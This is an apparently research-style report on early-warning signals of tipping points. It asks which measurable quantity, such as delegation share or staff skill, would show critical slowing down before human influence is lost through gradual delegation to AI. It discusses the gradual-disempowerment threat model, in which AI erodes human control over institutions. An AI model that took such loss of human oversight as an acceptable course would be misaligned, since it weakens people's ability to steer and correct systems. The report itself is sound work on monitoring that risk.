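# Which measure of human influence would slow down before a tipping point

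## What is slowing down, and why look for it in human influence?

Critical slowing down happens when a system nears a tipping point and the rate at which it recovers from small shocks falls towards zero. A tipping point is the value of a slowly changing condition at which the system's present stable state disappears and the system moves to another. Physicists first found this slowing in magnets, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) recount in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, and ecologists and climate scientists now look for it in lakes, fisheries and ocean currents. Human influence over society might also have a tipping point as decisions pass to artificial intelligence (AI). If it does, something measurable might recover more and more slowly beforehand, and it would be useful to know what.

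A public office that decides claims for unemployment benefit might hand the routine claims to an AI system, then the harder ones, until after some years its staff mostly read what the system has decided. If the system then fails, or the office wants to apply a rule differently, the staff have to decide claims themselves again. They may manage within a week, or they may find that the people who knew the work have left and nobody can train new ones. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) lists unemployment claims, court cases and permits among the work that US states already run through AI.

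Some employers have returned work to people after giving it to AI. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service after introducing a chatbot, then reversed the decision (ITPro); calls had increased (TechSpot). Ford re-employed or promoted more than 350 veteran engineers whose experience, much of it never written down, was missing from the data behind its AI systems. In a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, three in ten employers had cut positions after adopting AI and later restored them (Fortune, 2026). Other employers are less able to reverse course. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because the agency no longer has the resources, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). He would still limit what the AI agents may do and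 monitor them continuously. None of these cases demonstrates a tipping point. Ford could call on engineers who still knew the work, but an employer might not be able to do so after ten or fifteen years of delegation.

### Gradual disempowerment and its missing threshold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the same worry to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes the second reason and weakens the first. This can happen without any AI seizing power, because competition pushes each firm and ministry to hand over a little more to AI. A loss of influence in one system also spreads to the others,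 as when companies turn economic power into favourable regulation, and the eventual loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible. The paper suggests metrics such as the AI share of national income, and asks which thresholds or tipping points there are "beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised".

They pose that question without answering it, and later work has left it open. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) again lists the search for thresholds as a research priority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which normal institutional processes can no longer rebuild lost human expertise, but leaves its value to future research. The existence of a tipping point in human influence is therefore an assumption in all that follows.

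The thesis could be right even without a tipping point. Influence might decline smoothly as delegation increases, and a smooth decline need not slow any recovery. Feedback makes a tipping point conceivable. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and workers who stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes that takeover more likely. In the benefits office, staff who decide fewer claims by hand get less practice, which is a reason to hand over more claims. Such a loop produces two separate stable states only if it is strong enough, and *Gradual Disempowerment* does not estimate its strength. The pressure might also ease if technological progress were interrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume it won't be.

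### Stable states and the fold

A stable state is one to which a system returns after a small push. Global Tipping Points (2023) compares it to a ball in a well, which rolls back faster when the sides are steeper. A shock is a brief disturbance, such as an outage of the AI service or a flood of claims after a factory closes. Outages are fairly common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) cites the network-analysis firm Ookla, which counted 6 days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026 when one of four AI services drew more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. The recovery rate is the fraction of a small disturbance that dies away per unit of time.

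Suppose the office has two stable states. In the upper state, the staff decide enough claims to stay good at it. In the lower state, they have lost the skill and the AI decides nearly everything. After a bad month, practice restores the staff's ability if it is still above a boundary between the two states. Otherwise, it keeps falling. If the AI becomes steadily cheaper relative to staff, the upper state and the boundary move towards each other until they meet and vanish at the tipping point, leaving only the lower state. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

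Close to the meeting point, systems with a fold behave in much the same way whatever their details, and one short equation describes them. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, apply it to the system of currents that carries heat north through the Atlantic. With their scaling constants set to convenient values it reads

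dx/dt = −(x² + L).

Here x is the distance of the system's state from the place where the fold will happen, and L is the driving condition, which starts out negative and rises to zero at the tipping point. The system stands still where x² = −L, that is, at x = +√|L| and x = −√|L|. The first is the stable state and the second the boundary. A small disturbance y moves the system to x = √|L| + y. Putting that into the equation gives

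dy/dt = −2√|L| · y − y²,

and for small y the last term hardly matters. The disturbance therefore dies away at the rate r = 2√|L|, shrinking as e^(−rt), and r goes to zero together with L. That is critical slowing down.

Because of the square root, most of the proportional change in the recovery rate comes near the tipping point, so the warning comes late. When L has gone from −1 to −0.25, three quarters of the way to the tipping point, the recovery rate has only halved, from 2 to 1.

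The short equation leaves out the state into which the system falls. A fuller one, which Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, work through, keeps both:

dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ,

where φ is the driving condition. Two stable states exist as long as φ lies between about −0.385 and +0.385. Lowering φ endangers the upper one, whose recovery rate, calculated for this reference, is 2 at φ = 0, 0.86 at φ = −0.3 and 0.19 at φ = −0.38. Once the system has dropped, raising φ back to −0.3 does not help. It has to climb all the way to +0.385 before the lower state disappears in turn. This dependence on history, or hysteresis, is why an office that had tipped might need far more than its old budget to recover its old competence. It does not make the loss permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where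 people have lost influence and also have no realistic means of restoring it, and a fold by itself meets only the first condition.

### Why slow recovery shows in the data

Nobody can usually write down the equation of a real office or a real economy, so the recovery rate has to come from the fluctuations. Shocks keep arriving, and the system is always somewhere on its way back from the last few. Let s² be the variance that fresh shocks add per unit of time, and V the variance of the deviation y. Since y shrinks at the rate r, its square shrinks at the rate 2r, so recovery removes 2rV per unit of time while the shocks add s². The variance settles where the two balance:

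V = s² / 2r.

The second trace is lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next, a time Δt later. In the interval the old deviation shrinks by the factor e^(−rΔt). The new shocks have no connection with the old deviation and contribute nothing to the correlation, which leaves

autocorrelation = e^(−rΔt).

When a system recovers slowly, part of last month's disturbance is still present in this month's figures, so the effects of successive disturbances accumulate. The values below were calculated for this reference with Δt = 1, and the variance is in units of s².

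| Recovery rate r | Driving condition L | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | −0.0625 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | −0.0025 | 6.9 | 5 | 0.90 |

Both formulas assume that the fluctuations are small compared with the distance to the boundary. In the fold equation that distance is 2√|L|, which equals r, so it shrinks as the fluctuations grow. With s = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.035 in the first row of the table, where the distance is 1. In the last row the distance is 0.1 and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.11. The formula no longer holds there, and ordinary fluctuations would tip the system before L reached zero.

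### Fast shocks, slower recovery, slowest of all the driver

The method works only if shocks, recovery and the driving condition have well-separated timescales. Shocks must be short compared with recovery, or one disturbance overlaps with the next. The driving condition must change slowly compared with recovery, so that the system stays near its stable state, and slowly enough for someone to collect a long record before conditions change much. *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* reports that in simulated populations, the speed of the driver affected how detectable the signals were, partly by changing the length of the record and partly by changing the dynamics before the collapse.

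Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen simulated a driver that took 140 years to reach the tipping point. With a 50-year window, a rise in variance became detectable only after the driver had covered more than half the distance to that point, and near the end the average wait for a chance collapse was less than 50 years. By their figures, the warning is useful for roughly 40 of the 140 years. Their forecast that the Atlantic circulation will probably collapse between 2037 and 2109 has been disputed. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) attributes apparent warning signals in ocean salinity to improving measurement coverage.

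Their formula for the window also applies to the office. If the office's recovery rate starts at one per week and then halves, detecting the change in the variance at the 95% level requires windows of about 113 weeks, according to a calculation made for this reference. Counting claims daily instead of weekly would not shorten the windows much, because each day's count largely repeats the previous one. The driving condition needs to stay nearly constant for those two years or more. But at the conference where Rojas spoke, a Library of Congress official said that AI tools had improved dramatically within the past year. A driver that changes that fast is a serious obstacle to using the method on delegation, whichever quantity one measures.

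### Missed transitions and false alarms

A single large shock, such as a budget cut that removes half the staff in a month, can throw a system out of its stable state with no slowing beforehand. A driving condition that changes too fast can do the same, even when the state would have survived a slower change. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe both cases, as well as a few systems that recover faster as the transition nears.

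Harmless changes can also produce the signal. *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes* notes that recovery also slows before some transitions without a sudden jump. Variance also rises when the shocks grow. If s² doubles and r stays the same, V doubles just as it would if r had halved, but the autocorrelation does not change. An office could see this if its AI supplier had more and more outages. A trend in the data can mislead too. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) simulated growth and decay curves that cannot tip. Variability and autocorrelation rose together in eleven of them, and the false signals disappeared when they subtracted the trend.

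### What people care about, what they measure and what slows

Human societies have shown the signal at least once, in data with little obvious connection to what changed. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, studied five transformations in the American Southwest between about 500 and 1300. In their model, the variable that slows down is people's attitude to the established way of life, which recovers more slowly from a failed harvest as support for that way of life weakens. Because those attitudes can't be measured now, they counted felled trees, dated to the year by their rings, reasoning that unrest and insecurity would disturb building. Autocorrelation in tree-cutting rose before four of the five transformations, a pattern with about a 0.004 probability of arising by chance. The result is encouraging,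 though the link from trees to attitudes remains an inference. Evidence from financial markets is less encouraging, since *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports rising variability before crashes but no slowing.

The Pueblo study involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. The historian cares whether a social order lasted, the archaeologists could count trees, and the quantity that slowed, if the model is right, was attitude. The tree count was informative only because attitude affected it. A different record from the same villages might have shown no slowing, since recovery slows along just one combination of a system's variables. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) reports this kind of difference in a simple ocean model, where different observables of the same approaching collapse showed different trends.

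In the benefits office, people care whether the staff, and the public through them, still determine the outcome of claims. The office can measure the share of claims that the AI decides, or how often someone overturns its decisions. But if the office can tip at all, the staff's skill might be what slows down, or their number, or some mixture of the two that no one records. If a supplier's contract fixes the AI's share at 80%, that share will stay the same every week while the staff forget how to do the work.

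## Why can one variable slow down while another gives no sign?

A system with several variables has several recovery rates, and near a fold only one of them falls to zero. Whether a measurement shows the fall depends on how the variables act on one another. In the benefits office, take just the staff's skill and the backlog of undecided claims, and let k and w be their deviations from the usual level. Suppose, purely for illustration, that with time in weeks

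dk/dt = −0.1k

dw/dt = −0.5k − w.

Lost skill recovers slowly, by about a tenth of the gap each week. Staff clear an unusual backlog much faster by working longer hours, but claims pile up while skill is below normal. The four coefficients make up the system's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each variable affects its own rate of change and the other's when the system is close to its stable state.

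| | Effect of skill | Effect of backlog |
|---|---|---|
| on the change in skill | −0.1 | 0 |
| on the change in backlog | −0.5 | −1 |

An eigenvector of the Jacobian is a disturbance that keeps its proportions as it grows or shrinks, which most disturbances do not. Its eigenvalue is its growth rate, which is negative if the disturbance shrinks. The office has two eigenvectors. One is an unusual backlog with normal skill, and its eigenvalue is −1. The other is 0.56 units of extra backlog for each unit of missing skill, and its eigenvalue is −0.1. This second eigenvector is the slow direction, the combination of state variables along which recovery is slowest. If the office approaches a point where lost skill no longer comes back, the eigenvalue of −0.1 rises to zero while the other stays at −1.

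### Shocks that miss and measurements that miss

Suppose that several experienced caseworkers leave at once. Skill drops, and the backlog climbs for two or three weeks, then subsides with a half-life of about seven weeks. If a factory closes and a flood of claims arrives instead, the backlog jumps, but half of the excess is gone within five days because the caseworkers' skill hasn't changed. An inspector who timed the office's recovery only after floods of claims would call it healthy, however slowly skill was recovering by then. The backlog can show the slowing after a loss of skill, such as when the caseworkers leave.

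The general rule is a product. After a shock d, the slow part of an observable's deviation is

(c · v) × (u · d) × e^(−rt),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. Here c lists how much the observable depends on each variable, and v is the slow direction, which mathematicians call the right eigenvector. The first factor is therefore how much the observable changes when the system moves along the slow direction. The list u is the left eigenvector. It gives the weight with which a push on each variable moves the system along the slow direction, so the second factor measures how much of the shock gets there. In the office u is 1 for skill and 0 for backlog. If either factor is zero, the slowing is invisible. An AI share that a contract holds at 80% has a first factor of zero, and a flood of claims has a second factor of zero.

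*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) states the same condition for noisy systems with many variables and applies it to a simple climate model of temperatures from pole to pole. A slow mode matters for a measurement only if both the measurement and the perturbation couple to it. If shocks reach the slow direction, the variance along it must rise, unless those shocks weaken at the same pace as the recovery, as *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* points out.

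A measurement can pick up part of the warning signal. Patterson, Strang and Abbott (2019) found in *How to avoid silent catastrophes by improving early warning signal detection* that the strength of the signal grows with the square of the cosine of the angle between the slow direction and the direction of observation. A measurement 30 degrees off keeps three quarters of the signal, one at 60 degrees keeps a quarter, and one at 80 degrees keeps only 3%. Signals also become harder to detect as the number of species in a system grows. One reason, calculated for this reference, is that the squared cosine averages 1/n for a measurement that points in a random direction among n variables. These angles are meaningful only if the variables share a scale, because counting claims in thousands instead of single claims would change them all.

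### A predator that collapses without warning

Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, gave the problem its best-known example. Their model contains juvenile prey J, adult prey A and a predator P that eats only adults:

dJ/dt = A − J/(1 + J²) − 0.05J

dA/dt = J/(1 + J²) − AP − 0.1A

dP/dt = AP − mP.

Adults produce young at rate A, and juveniles mature at rate J/(1 + J²). The maturation rate peaks at J = 1 and then declines, because crowded juveniles grow slowly. The driving condition is the predator's death rate m. As it rises, predators need more adult prey to keep up their numbers. More adults produce more young, the young crowd each other, and beyond a certain point fewer of them mature into the adults that predators eat. At m ≈ 0.553 the state with many predators disappears. Predator density then falls from 0.80 to 0.10 and juvenile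 density rises from 1.12 to 8.8, according to a calculation made for this reference from the model's equations. The predators recover only if their death rate falls back to about 0.435.

Boerlijst and his co-authors raised m in steps of 0.001 and simulated 60,000 time units at each step, applying small random shocks to the death rates. They tracked autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The results depended on which group the shocks hit.

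| Shocks enter through | Juveniles | Adults | Predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| juveniles only | warning | none | none |
| adults only | none | none | none |
| all three groups, independently | warning | none | none |
| all three groups, identically | none | none | none |

The predators, whose collapse a manager would want to foresee, showed no warning signs in any of the four cases. When the shocks hit only adults, or were identical for all three groups, autocorrelation fell in every group as the collapse approached, which an observer relying on the usual signs would have taken to mean that the system was becoming more resilient.

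Boerlijst and colleagues explain the difference by the directions of the eigenvectors, and a calculation made for this reference supports this. At the point of collapse, the slow direction is 1 for juveniles, 0 for adults and −0.09 for predators, so a slow swing in the system consists almost wholly of changes in juvenile numbers. The slow swing in predators has less than 1% of the variance of the swing in juveniles, and ordinary fluctuations easily hide it. Adults have no part in the slow swing because predator numbers hold steady only when A equals m. Any surplus of adults feeds more predators, which then eat the surplus.

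The left eigenvector is 0.80 for juveniles, 0 for adults and −1 for predators. Because the adult weight is zero, a shock to adults does not push the system along the slow direction. An extra adult adds juveniles at rate 1 and predators at rate 0.80, and with the weights 0.80 and −1 these effects cancel exactly. Identical shocks to all three death rates nearly cancel too. A bad season removes juveniles and predators in proportion to their densities, 1.12 and 0.80, which after weighting pushes the system by 0.90 one way and 0.80 the other. About a tenth of the push remains, which leaves about a hundredth of the variance. The fluctuations that are still visible come from the other two eigenvectors, which describe oscillations between adults and predators that die out faster as the collapse nears.

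The lack of warning doesn't depend on the details of the noise. Boerlijst and his co-authors found it again with shocks that persist over time, with shocks applied directly to the number of adults, and at the tipping point on the way back, at m ≈ 0.435. They also applied independent shocks to all the juvenile consumers in a much more detailed published model, which has three levels of the food chain and consumers that differ in body size. Neither juveniles nor adults showed a warning before the top predator collapsed. Monitoring juveniles is therefore not a general solution, and choosing what to measure requires knowing the slow direction of the particular system.

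### The reply: very late is not never

In *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?*, Negahbani, Steyn-Ross and colleagues (2016) reran the three-variable model and disputed the conclusion that early warning signals are not universal. They argue that adult density shouldn't be expected to give a warning, because it always equals m, rises in a straight line and doesn't jump at the collapse. Predator density does jump, but its variance falls over most of the approach and rises only very near the end.

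To see that turn, they located the collapse point to many decimal places, approached it in ever smaller steps and made the shocks thousands of times weaker than those Boerlijst and his co-authors used. Shocks of the original size would have pushed the system into the other state before anyone could measure its variance so close to the collapse. With the weaker shocks, variance rose in juveniles and predators even when all three groups received identical shocks, as expected if the cancellation is almost complete. Shocks to adults alone still produced no rise in any group.

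They also criticised the coefficient of variation, because a change in the mean can disguise a change in the fluctuations. This can't explain much of the disagreement about the predator, because its mean density falls only from 0.84 at m = 0.4 to 0.80 before the collapse, according to a calculation for this reference. The groups disagree because one was able to examine the system closer to the collapse than the other.

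Negahbani and his co-authors then used observability, a measure from control engineering of how well the state of the whole system could be reconstructed from the record of a single variable and its rates of change. They express it as a coefficient between 0 and 1. Close to the collapse, it is about 0.08 for juveniles, 0.0006 for predators and practically zero for adults. Far from the collapse, below a death rate of roughly 0.475, the predator record is more informative than the juvenile record. The best variable to watch can thus change as a system nears a tipping point, and a measure chosen because it tracked the system well earlier may be a poor one later.

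Negahbani and colleagues are right mathematically that recovery slows before this fold and that the slowing eventually reaches the predator. But they concede that signs of it would be very hard to observe in predators or adults, in the field or even in a controlled laboratory. So the 2013 paper's practical claim still holds. A population can collapse with no usable warning in its own numbers, and depending on where shocks enter the system, there may be no warning in any other numbers either.

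### Masking

A measurement that is only partly aligned with the slow direction picks up other fluctuations as well. Masking is the hiding of the slowing signal by these ordinary fluctuations in the same observable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, give it a formula. They split the observable into a part along the slow direction, which follows the fold equation, and a part at right angles to it, which fluctuates as it always has and recovers at a constant rate b. If the two parts are independent, their variances add up:

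V = sX² / (4√|L|) + sY² / (2b).

Both terms have the form s²/2r, with r = 2√|L| in the first and r = b in the second. sX² and sY² are the shock variances as they appear in the observable. As the angle between the observable and the slow direction increases, sX² shrinks and sY² grows. The first term grows without limit as L goes to zero, so the signal eventually appears unless the angle is exactly 90 degrees. But far from the tipping point, the constant second term can hide this signal.

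An example worked out for this reference shows how much masking delays the warning. Let sX² = 1 and b = 1, start at |L| = 0.25, and suppose an analyst notices a rise in variance once it reaches 50%. Without masking, V starts at 0.5 and reaches the required 0.75 at |L| = 0.111. With sY² = 10, V starts at 5.5 and has to reach 8.25. The masking term contributes a constant 5, so the slow part must rise from 0.5 to 3.25, which happens only when |L| has fallen to 0.006. The last column of the table assumes that the driving condition changes at a steady rate and reaches the tipping point after ten years.

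| sY² (with sX² = 1) | Angle, if shocks are equally strong in both directions | \|L\| at a 50% rise in variance | Distance already covered | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.111 | 56% | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 45° | 0.063 | 75% | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 72° | 0.006 | 98% | 3 months |

Even the three months are optimistic. The table depends only on the ratio of the two shock variances, so it holds however small the shocks are. If shocks along the slow direction were as strong as in the earlier example, s = 0.05, the state would by then have a standard deviation of 0.09 with the boundary only 0.15 away, so it would probably have crossed already.

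Autocorrelation is masked in the same way, because the observable's autocorrelation is an average of the two parts' autocorrelations, weighted by their variances. Three quarters of the way to the tipping point, it has risen from 0.37 to 0.61 without masking but only to 0.41 with sY² = 10, a change too small to distinguish from chance in most real records.

Masking also makes the tipping point look farther away than it is. In the pure fold, |L| is proportional to 1/V², and an analyst who mistakes the observable for the slow variable will use that rule. If the variance has risen to 1.5 times its starting value, the rule implies that |L| has shrunk by a factor of 2.25, to 0.111, with 44% of the distance still to go. In the masked case, only 2.4% remains. The error is always in this direction because the constant term reduces the proportional rise in variance, which makes the change in L look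 smaller. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that ignoring the masking term leads people to underestimate the risk, and that the absence of a signal is no evidence that a tipping point is far away.

Someone who knew the size of the masking term could subtract it. Finding its size would require a record from a time when the slow part hardly fluctuated, or a second observable, and the subtraction would only work if the ordinary fluctuations had stayed the same. They might well change in an office that is handing work to AI. An AI system that treats similar claims alike could make the weekly figures steadier, and the total variance might then fall while the slow part of it grew.

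### Shocks that hit several variables at once

The masking formula assumes that the two parts receive separate shocks, but they often share them, since a budget cut or an outage affects many things in an office together. Morr, Boers and Ashwin (2023), in *Internal noise interference to warnings of tipping points*, show that the effects of shared shocks can interfere with each other. Even when the slow part and the rest don't influence each other, variance and autocorrelation in some observables can then fail to signal the approaching fold, and in others they can falsely signal one.

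Suppose we measure the accuracy of the office's decisions. An AI outage forces staff to decide claims by hand, which improves their skill a little, but they also hurry, which at first lowers accuracy by twice as much as the added skill raises it. The effect of haste fades at a rate of 1 per week. A calculation for this reference tracks the variance of accuracy as the recovery rate of skill declines from 1. In units of the shock variance, it starts at 0.5, falls to 0.33 when the recovery rate is 0.55, and returns to 0.5 only when the rate reaches a third. By then the driving condition has covered 89% of the distance to the tipping point. The variance can also give a false alarm. If skill became more resilient and its recovery rate rose from 0.55 to 1, the variance would grow by half.

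### Inertia, and measuring changes instead of levels

Some systems keep moving after a push has ended. A hiring plan, for example, goes on adding staff long after the shortage that prompted it. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen model this inertia by giving the system both a position and a velocity, with friction that damps the motion. As the fold approaches, the variance of the position grows without limit, while the variance of the velocity stays constant. The velocity's autocorrelation settles at a value that depends only on the friction. A record of the velocity alone, however long, would therefore show no critical slowing down.

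The position's autocorrelation is always higher with inertia than in a comparable system without it, and it climbs faster near the tipping point, which makes the slowing easier to detect. When friction is strong, however, the autocorrelation is already close to 1 far from the tipping point and has little room to rise. Persistent shocks make the variance increase more steeply, but they also make the fluctuations last longer, so an analyst needs a longer record to measure the increase.

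Official statistics often report changes, such as growth since the previous quarter, and that weakens the signal even in a system with no inertia. For an ordinary slowing variable, the variance of the change from one measurement to the next is

(s²/r) × (1 − e^(−rΔt)).

A fall in the recovery rate from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance of the level tenfold. The variance of the change over Δt = 1, calculated for this reference, rises only from 0.63 to 0.95 in units of s², and it can never exceed 1. Slow recovery keeps a variable away from its equilibrium for longer, and taking differences removes most of that signal. For any measure of human influence, the level will therefore usually be more useful than the growth rate.

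### What would be lost and what would warn

People tend to monitor the thing they fear losing. In the predator model that would have been the wrong choice, and Boerlijst and his co-authors note that real monitoring often has the same gap, because surveys of exploited fish stocks commonly count only the older, more mature individuals. The Atlantic overturning circulation is a more consequential example. Its strength is the obvious measure of its condition and clearly distinguishes a working circulation from a collapsed one. Yet Lohmann (2026) reports in *Predicting tipping points* that in several models the strength shows no rise in fluctuations before the collapse. A variable can clearly distinguish two states and still be useless for anticipating the jump between them, because the jump need not point along the slow direction.

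Whether a variable gives warning can depend on how the same raw measurements are combined. In *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points*, Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues (2024) simulated a classic two-variable model of the Atlantic circulation, which tracks the differences in temperature (T) and salinity (S) between equatorial and polar water. The strength of the circulation is T − S, and its variance doubled before the collapse. The variance of T + S, a quantity no one would think of protecting, rose much more strongly and steadily. The variance of 2T − S hardly rose.

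Their explanation suggests how to look for a good measure. Near a tipping point, large fluctuations lead increasingly towards the edge state, the unstable state on the boundary through which the system would leave. The most useful observables are therefore those that differ clearly between the edge state and the present one. For the benefits office, this means asking how an office on the brink differs from a healthy one, rather than what a lost office looks like. An office on the brink might still decide claims as quickly and correctly as ever, but have only two people left who could train a newcomer. The number of people able to teach the work would then be a better measure to watch than the office's service to the public, even though that service is what is at stake.

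Collecting dozens of indicators and seeing which of them slow down isn't a safe way to choose a measure, as Lohmann explains. When researchers searched a simulated collapse of the Atlantic circulation for regions and variables with growing variability, they found equally many in which it shrank. A large enough set of social statistics would likewise contain some with rising autocorrelation in any decade. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (Lohmann and Gottwald, 2025) estimates the slow direction directly from the data, but this takes a long record of many variables at once. Without such a record, the choice of measure has to be justified by the mechanism. If less practice leads to more delegation, and more delegation to less practice, a good candidate is a quantity inside that loop that shocks affect and that takes time to rebuild.

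## In existing models of delegation to AI, which variable slows?

Researchers have begun to write the loop between practice and delegation as equations, so we can calculate which variable slows. In two models from March 2026, delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI, is the variable that slows near the high-skill state. As AI improves, a chance rise in delegation takes longer to die away, while skill either recovers at an unchanged pace or recovers slowly all along. Models with other assumptions give different answers, and nobody has yet tested any of these models on a real case of tipping.

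### Capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, follow two quantities that run from 0 to 1, human capability H and delegation D:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D).

People learn at rate α, but only from the fraction of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. They also learn faster if they already know something. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows someone who has lost all capability to start learning again, very slowly. People forget at rate β on delegated tasks. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability K exceeds the human's. The δ term represents social pressure, since people delegate more when others do.

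For any K below 1 there are two stable states, one where people have full capability and delegate nothing, and one where they have no capability and delegate everything. The boundary between the two outcomes runs through a saddle, a state that attracts from some directions and repels in others. As K rises, the saddle moves towards the high-capability state and reaches it at K = 1, where that state stops being stable. This is a transcritical bifurcation, which differs from a fold in that the two states pass through each other instead of vanishing.

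The evidence for the equations is uneven. Park and his co-authors estimated the forgetting rate in four fields, including colonoscopy and exam performance after using GPT-4, from a single observed decline in each. For example, a 17% drop after four sessions gives β = −ln(0.83)/4 = 0.047 per session. As they acknowledge, a model with one free parameter can always fit one observation. In a more demanding test, they fitted the mathematics scores of 15 countries in the PISA tests between 2003 and 2022. Three parameters account for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores, with α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. However, they replaced D with each country's internet adoption, so this fit tests only the first equation. It cannot show whether people delegate more when they lose capability, and without that response there is no feedback loop and no tipping point. Park and his co-authors say the evidence supports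 their decay rates but not yet the two stable states.

### A threshold at 0.85 that depends on the starting point

Their best-known number, a "critical threshold" near K = 0.85, comes from simulations with 100 agents over 200 steps. Average capability ends at 0.594 for K = 0.85, 0.162 for K = 0.90 and 0.045 for K = 0.95, and the decline is steepest near the threshold.

In the equations, though, the high-capability state survives up to K = 1. The simulated agents collapse at a lower K because they start at about H = 0.8 and D = 0.1, where an AI with K = 0.85 is already better than they are, so they delegate more from the first step. In a calculation for this reference with the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), that starting point leads to collapse for any K above about 0.75, even without noise. The simulations also include AI failures and a "scope" setting that the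 two equations lack, which may explain why the simulated threshold is higher. In the paper's supplement, agents who start at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 keep almost all their capability until K is close to 1, so the 0.85 threshold depends on the agents' starting H and D.

Translating K into something measurable is harder. Park and his co-authors divide an AI model's score by an expert's on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law. The average ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By that measure, professional work passed the threshold in 2023, and no high-capability state is left wherever a model matches the experts. Yet doctors and lawyers still do much of their work themselves. Park and his co-authors treat the ratios as upper bounds, but an office can't use an upper bound that is already past the threshold to work out how far it is from the threshold.

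### Delegation slows and capability does not

The question of what slows doesn't depend on where exactly the threshold lies. At H = 1 and D = 0 the Jacobian is

| | Effect of capability | Effect of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| on the change in capability | −α(1 + ε) | −β |
| on the change in delegation | 0 | −γ(1 − K) |

One off-diagonal entry of the matrix is zero, so the two eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. Capability recovers at the rate α(1 + ε), regardless of what AI can do. Delegation recovers at the rate γ(1 − K), which goes to zero as K approaches 1. At the baseline rates, delegation's recovery rate is 0.25 for K = 0.5, 0.075 for K = 0.85 and 0.025 for K = 0.95, while capability's stays at 0.05. Delegation's recovery rate is proportional to the remaining distance, 1 − K, so this warning would come earlier than at a fold, where the recovery rate is proportional to the square root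 of the distance.

The rest was calculated for this report. Near K = 1, the slow direction combines each unit of extra delegation with β/α units of lost capability, which is 0.3 units at the values fitted to the PISA scores and 0.6 at the simulation baseline. The slow fluctuations in capability therefore have only about a tenth of the variance of those in delegation at the fitted values, and about a third at the baseline. The left eigenvector is 0 for capability and 1 for delegation, so a shock to capability alone doesn't move the system along the slow direction. If several experienced caseworkers left the benefits office, the lost skill would recover as fast near the tipping point as far from it. In the simpler example of the previous section, by contrast, skill was slow and the backlog was fast.

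Park and his co-authors recommend looking for critical slowing down in skill metrics, but by their own equations capability is a weaker choice than delegation. Capability would show the slowing only faintly, and only after a shock that had first changed delegation. At the baseline rates, delegation also changes faster than capability until K reaches about 0.90, so for most of the approach to the tipping point, the slowest fluctuations in a capability record would come from ordinary learning and forgetting. An AI outage would be a more informative shock, since it forces people to stop delegating for a while. But outages also give people practice. In the simulations at K = 0.9, making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised final capability from 0.127 to 0.346, so monitoring through frequent outages would change the system being measured, making it safer.

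### Skill and reliance

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, reach a similar picture from different equations. A learner has skill θ, relies on AI for a fraction p of tasks, and compares the results with those of an AI of skill q:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − q)²].

The learner gains skill by correcting errors on tasks done alone, and loses skill on delegated tasks at a rate set by Δ. Reliance rises when the AI's expected error, (1 − q)², is smaller than the learner's, and κ sets how quickly the learner responds. The default values are q = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2.

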